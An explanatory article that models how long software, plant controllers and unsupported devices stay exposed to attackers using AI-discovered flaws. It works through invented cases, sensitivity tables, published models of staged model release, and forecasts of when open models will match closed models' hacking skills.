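The attacker can get in by either of two routes. Finding the flaw unaided works from day A. Working backwards from the fix requires both a public fix and a good enough model, so the attacker can't begin until the later of P and N, and then needs b more days. Exposure starts on the earlier of the two:

start = min(A, max(P, N) + b)

exposure = D − start, or zero if D comes first.

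A and N need separate estimates because finding flaws and building exploits are different skills, as Epoch AI stresses. P is the day the changed code becomes public, which for open-source software may be weeks before the update reaches users.

### Three invented cases

In all three cases, N is day 147 (1 September 2026) and A is day 240 (3 December 2026). N is close to a real date, since the two-week delay Axios reported puts the release of GLM-5.3's weights at about day 143. A is a guess, since nobody can know in advance when an attacker will find a particular flaw.

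| System | P | b | Exposure starts | Exposure ends | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 200 | 1 | 201 | 219 | 18 |
| Plant controller | 200 | 2 | 202 | 565 | 363 |
| Unsupported device | never | none | 240 | 1,500 | 1,260 |

The browser's 19 days between publication and installation match the median wait for a Firefox release that Xiao and colleagues found.

The controller's owner waits a year for a maintenance stop. The unsupported device never gets a fix, so its exposure ends only when the owner retires it in May 2030. If the flaw is in a shared component and its developers fix newer versions on day 200, attackers can learn from that fix too. With b at 2, the old device's exposure would start on day 202 and last 1,298 days.

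A system with several flaws is exposed whenever an attacker can use at least one of them. If one flaw exposes the controller from day 202 to day 565 and another from day 500 to day 930, its total exposure is 728 days, because the overlap counts only once.

### Which delays help?

The table changes the controller's numbers and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Exposure starts | Exposure ends | Days exposed |
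|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 565 | 363 |
| Double A | 202 | 565 | 363 |
| Double N | 240 | 565 | 325 |
| Double both A and N | 296 | 565 | 269 |
| Raise b from 2 days to 30 | 230 | 565 | 335 |
| Install the fix 183 days after publication | 202 | 383 | 181 |
| Double both A and N, and install after 183 days | 296 | 383 | 87 |

Doubling A alone does not shorten the controller's exposure, because the attacker can use the published fix. Doubling N alone shortens it by only 38 days, because the attacker can find the flaw unaided on day 240. Even if governments and AI companies managed to delay both skills for twice as long, the controller would be exposed for only 94 fewer days. A second maintenance stop each year would shorten the exposure by 182 days.

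If the owner always installs the fix 365 days after it is published, publishing it anywhere between day 147 and day 238 leaves the length of the exposure unchanged, because its start and end move together. Before day 147, publishing a day earlier shortens the exposure by a day, because attackers don't yet have a model that can use the fix. After day 238, each day of delay lengthens the exposure by a day, because attackers no longer need the fix.

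For a state that already has the capability, A is 0. The browser is exposed to that state for 219 days, the controller for 565 and the unsupported device for 1,500. Delaying the release of open models doesn't shorten any of these periods, but installing the controller's fix on day 383 still shortens the controller's exposure by 182 days. If the state knew of the flaw before April 2026, its opportunity began earlier.

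### Using ranges instead of single dates

Few of these dates are certain. A supplier may know P to the day, while A could be out by years.

For a skill that has just appeared in a closed model, an owner can start with an N of roughly 120 to 215 days, based on the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured. Open models may match a sudden jump sooner or later than this, so the owner should also allow for dates outside the range.

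Laboratory results alone underestimate b because they time only the writing of the exploit. The PaperCut attacker, for example, worked for under four hours but started four days after the advisory. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the venture capital firm a16z, reports that successful break-ins followed the first attempts within three days during the PHP attacks. A range of one to ten days is reasonable for a serious flaw in widely used software that attackers can reach from the internet.

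Suppose a utility has to update its remote-access server. Attackers already have a suitable model, and are equally likely to need 1, 4 or 10 days. The utility is equally likely to install the fix after 3, 7 or 14 days. That makes nine combinations:

| | Attackers need 1 day | 4 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix installed after 3 days | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After 7 days | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| After 14 days | 13 | 10 | 4 |

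The server is never exposed in three of the nine combinations, and the average exposure across all nine is 4.2 days. Subtracting the average time to attack (5 days) from the average time to install (8 days) would give only 3 days. That estimate is too low because it counts installations that finish before the attack as negative exposure, when they should count as zero.

With more inputs, a spreadsheet can draw a random value from each range, apply the formula and repeat this thousands of times. The share of results above zero is the chance of any exposure. Inputs that depend on the same event have to vary together in each draw, because one new open model, for example, may bring both A and N forward.

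Installation dates at a plant also tend to move in large steps. If the controller's new firmware isn't ready for the stop on day 565, the owner has to wait until day 930. A one-in-four chance of that delay raises the average exposure from 363 days to about 454, although the most likely exposure is still 363 days.

### Why exposure is not the chance of attack

Attackers never use most flaws. Mosk found that before Project Glasswing began, they exploited only 1.4% of its launch companies' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. The chance that they use a given flaw against a given pump is even smaller.

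To turn exposure into a probability, an owner must estimate how often attackers would strike an exposed system. Suppose a controller that anyone can reach has a 1% chance of a successful attack in each month of exposure. The total chance is about 11% over 12 months and about 6% over 6 months.

The chance also depends on who can reach the controller. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), a simulation of how attackers respond to patching policies, gives flaws on machines that don't face the internet a quarter of the weight of those on machines that do, though this weight is assumed rather than measured. If taking the controller off the internet cuts the monthly chance to 0.25%, the chance over a full year is about 3%, so the owner gains more than by patching six months sooner, and gains most by doing both.

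A constant monthly rate of attack is a reasonable assumption for criminals who attack whatever they find, but not for a state that is waiting for a crisis. An owner worried about a state should estimate the chance that a crisis will begin before the fix is installed.

How much harm an attack does depends on detection and recovery. With an 11% chance of an attack that stops the water for 14 days, the average loss of service is about a day and a half. If staff can restore the supply in two days, the average falls to about five hours. Quick detection also matters when attackers find a flaw first, because the maker can't start on a fix until somebody notices. Even then, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research that Mosk cites.

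### Published models

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long an AI company should give a new model only to defenders before releasing it to everyone. For Mythos Preview, the estimate is about 168 days. That period would have ended on 22 September 2026, a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Their model divides time into weeks. Every week, the attacker and the defender can each attempt one step, and a better AI model makes success more likely. Since nobody has measured these chances directly, the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results while playing the roles of five security experts.

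The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Each week, an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw and, once it is found, a 26% chance of building an exploit, so the two steps take about 7 weeks. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to find the flaw, then write, test and release a fix. An attacker who only has Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks. Giving defenders the model first lets them release the fix before the attacker is ready, on average, but customers take another 9 weeks to install it everywhere.

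The conclusion that defenders should get Mythos Preview first is more robust than the figure of 168 days. When Landolt and colleagues varied the chances within the simulated experts' range of opinion, giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 95% of cases. But the 168 days applies to two flaws. The figure for one flaw is 84 days, and real products have many more than two. The result also depends on an arbitrary cost for each week of delay, and the 9 weeks for installation come from the software industry. Landolt and colleagues write that their calibration does not give "a precise duration". For a controller that takes a year to patch, a 168-day window would end long before most owners had installed the patch.

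Of the inputs tested, the speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded in the model. The speed of working backwards from a fix to the flaw had the smallest effect, partly because a modeled attacker who can't do that can usually find the flaw unaided.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed installation date with a queue. Flaws wait for a team that can fix a limited number each month, so the delay depends on the team's spare capacity. In this model, a team that can fix 12 flaws a month and receives 10 takes half a month on average to deal with each one. The average rises to one month if the team receives 11, and to ten months if it receives 11.9. A flood of AI-discovered flaws could therefore make D much later even if no single fix became harder to install.

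The model also lets attackers attract more attackers, as can happen when an exploit spreads. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity. Otherwise, a few flaws that go unpatched for a very long time attract so many attacks that the average is infinite. If AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, the average can still become infinite, because either the defenders' discovery rate or their spare patching capacity may not keep up. Real attackers eventually run out of targets or lose interest, so the infinite average is a warning sign rather than a forecast. In a second version of the model, interest in each flaw fades over time.

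The time needed to fix everything depends on how much each repair covers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) includes a case in which each search finds one of a program's possible attacks at random, including ones that defenders have already blocked. If there are 100 possible attacks and each repair blocks only one, defenders need about 519 searches on average to block them all, including 100 to find the last one. If each repair blocks a whole class of ten, they need about 29 on average. This assumes that every class is equally easy to find, and a class that searches rarely find could still take a long time.

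The Cloud Security Alliance has also published equations for the contest between attackers and defenders, but it compares them to the Drake Equation, which estimates the number of detectable alien civilisations from mostly unknown quantities. It says its own variables are "not directly measurable". The equations can show which way a change would push the result, but an owner can't use them to choose a date for a maintenance stop.

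### What forecasters assume

Forecasts of the window differ mainly in what they count as its end. Saxe gives the earliest date, June 2026, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argues that attackers never needed to match Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 already let them run long hacking tasks without a company watching.

This disagreement makes no difference in the three invented cases, because their fixes come out long after June. It matters a lot for the pump controller that contains wolfSSL, because the wolfSSL fix became public on day 2. If the pump's owner installs the new firmware on 1 March 2027 (day 328) and b is 2, the pump is exposed for 179 days with N at 147, and for 256 days with N at 70 (mid-June).

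*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. On that estimate, Chinese models would match April's American models around November 2026. The paper also cites a British government assessment that AI hacking capabilities double every four months. At that pace, the best models would be more than three times as capable by November, so a utility would face a new deadline for each new hacking skill.

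Citizen Hacker's anonymous April 2026 forecast, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, gave an 85% chance that open models would match Mythos Preview by the end of the year. According to Citizen Hacker's *The Metric*, the forecast is based on how long open models took to match closed models' scores on a programming test, a lag that had fallen from 440 days to 106. The main trend line has only five or six data points, and programming is a poor stand-in for hacking. The forecast looks good for finding flaws but remains unproven for whole attacks.

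In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn wrote in September 2026 that defenders had about a year before an open model would match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That estimate is generous, since jyn puts the usual lag of GLM models at three to six months. jyn also reports that GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. Nobody had published hacking scores for the smaller version, but if it is nearly as good as the full model, the window has already closed for attackers who can't rent servers.

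Mowshowitz reports that many participants at a small conference in October predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months, between April and October 2027. Some of them advised people to prepare at home for interruptions to power and water. A forecast of damage should carry more uncertainty than a forecast about models alone, because attackers must have both the capability and the will to use it.

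### What should change an estimate

An owner should recalculate when new evidence changes one of the inputs.

| New evidence | What to change |
|---|---|
| An open model builds complete exploits more reliably | Move N earlier |
| Two groups independently report the same flaw | Move A earlier |
| Attackers use the flaw before a fix exists | Treat A as already past |
| Details of a coming fix leak | Treat P as the day of the leak |
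| A supplier delays new firmware, or a plant cancels a stop | Move D later |
| A scan finds the device on the internet | Raise the chance of attack |

Two public measures help estimate when models gain new skills. Epoch AI combines tests of exploit building into an index, and the day an open model passes Mythos Preview's score on it would be a good date for N. UK AISI estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the faster trend. AISI says the curve is not a prediction, but another sudden rise would be a reason to bring forward the dates for the next round of skills.

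Attackers can also improve without a new model. According to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos has shown that better software around an existing model can bring the hacking skills of leading models within reach. A new tool of this kind can suddenly change both A and N.

Official listings of exploited flaws come late. In the simulation of patching policies, evidence of an attack appears one period after the attack begins, and the listing can follow one period later. An owner who patches in response to the listing first benefits in the third period after the attacks began. For a firewall or remote-access server, the release of the fix is a better signal to patch than the listing.
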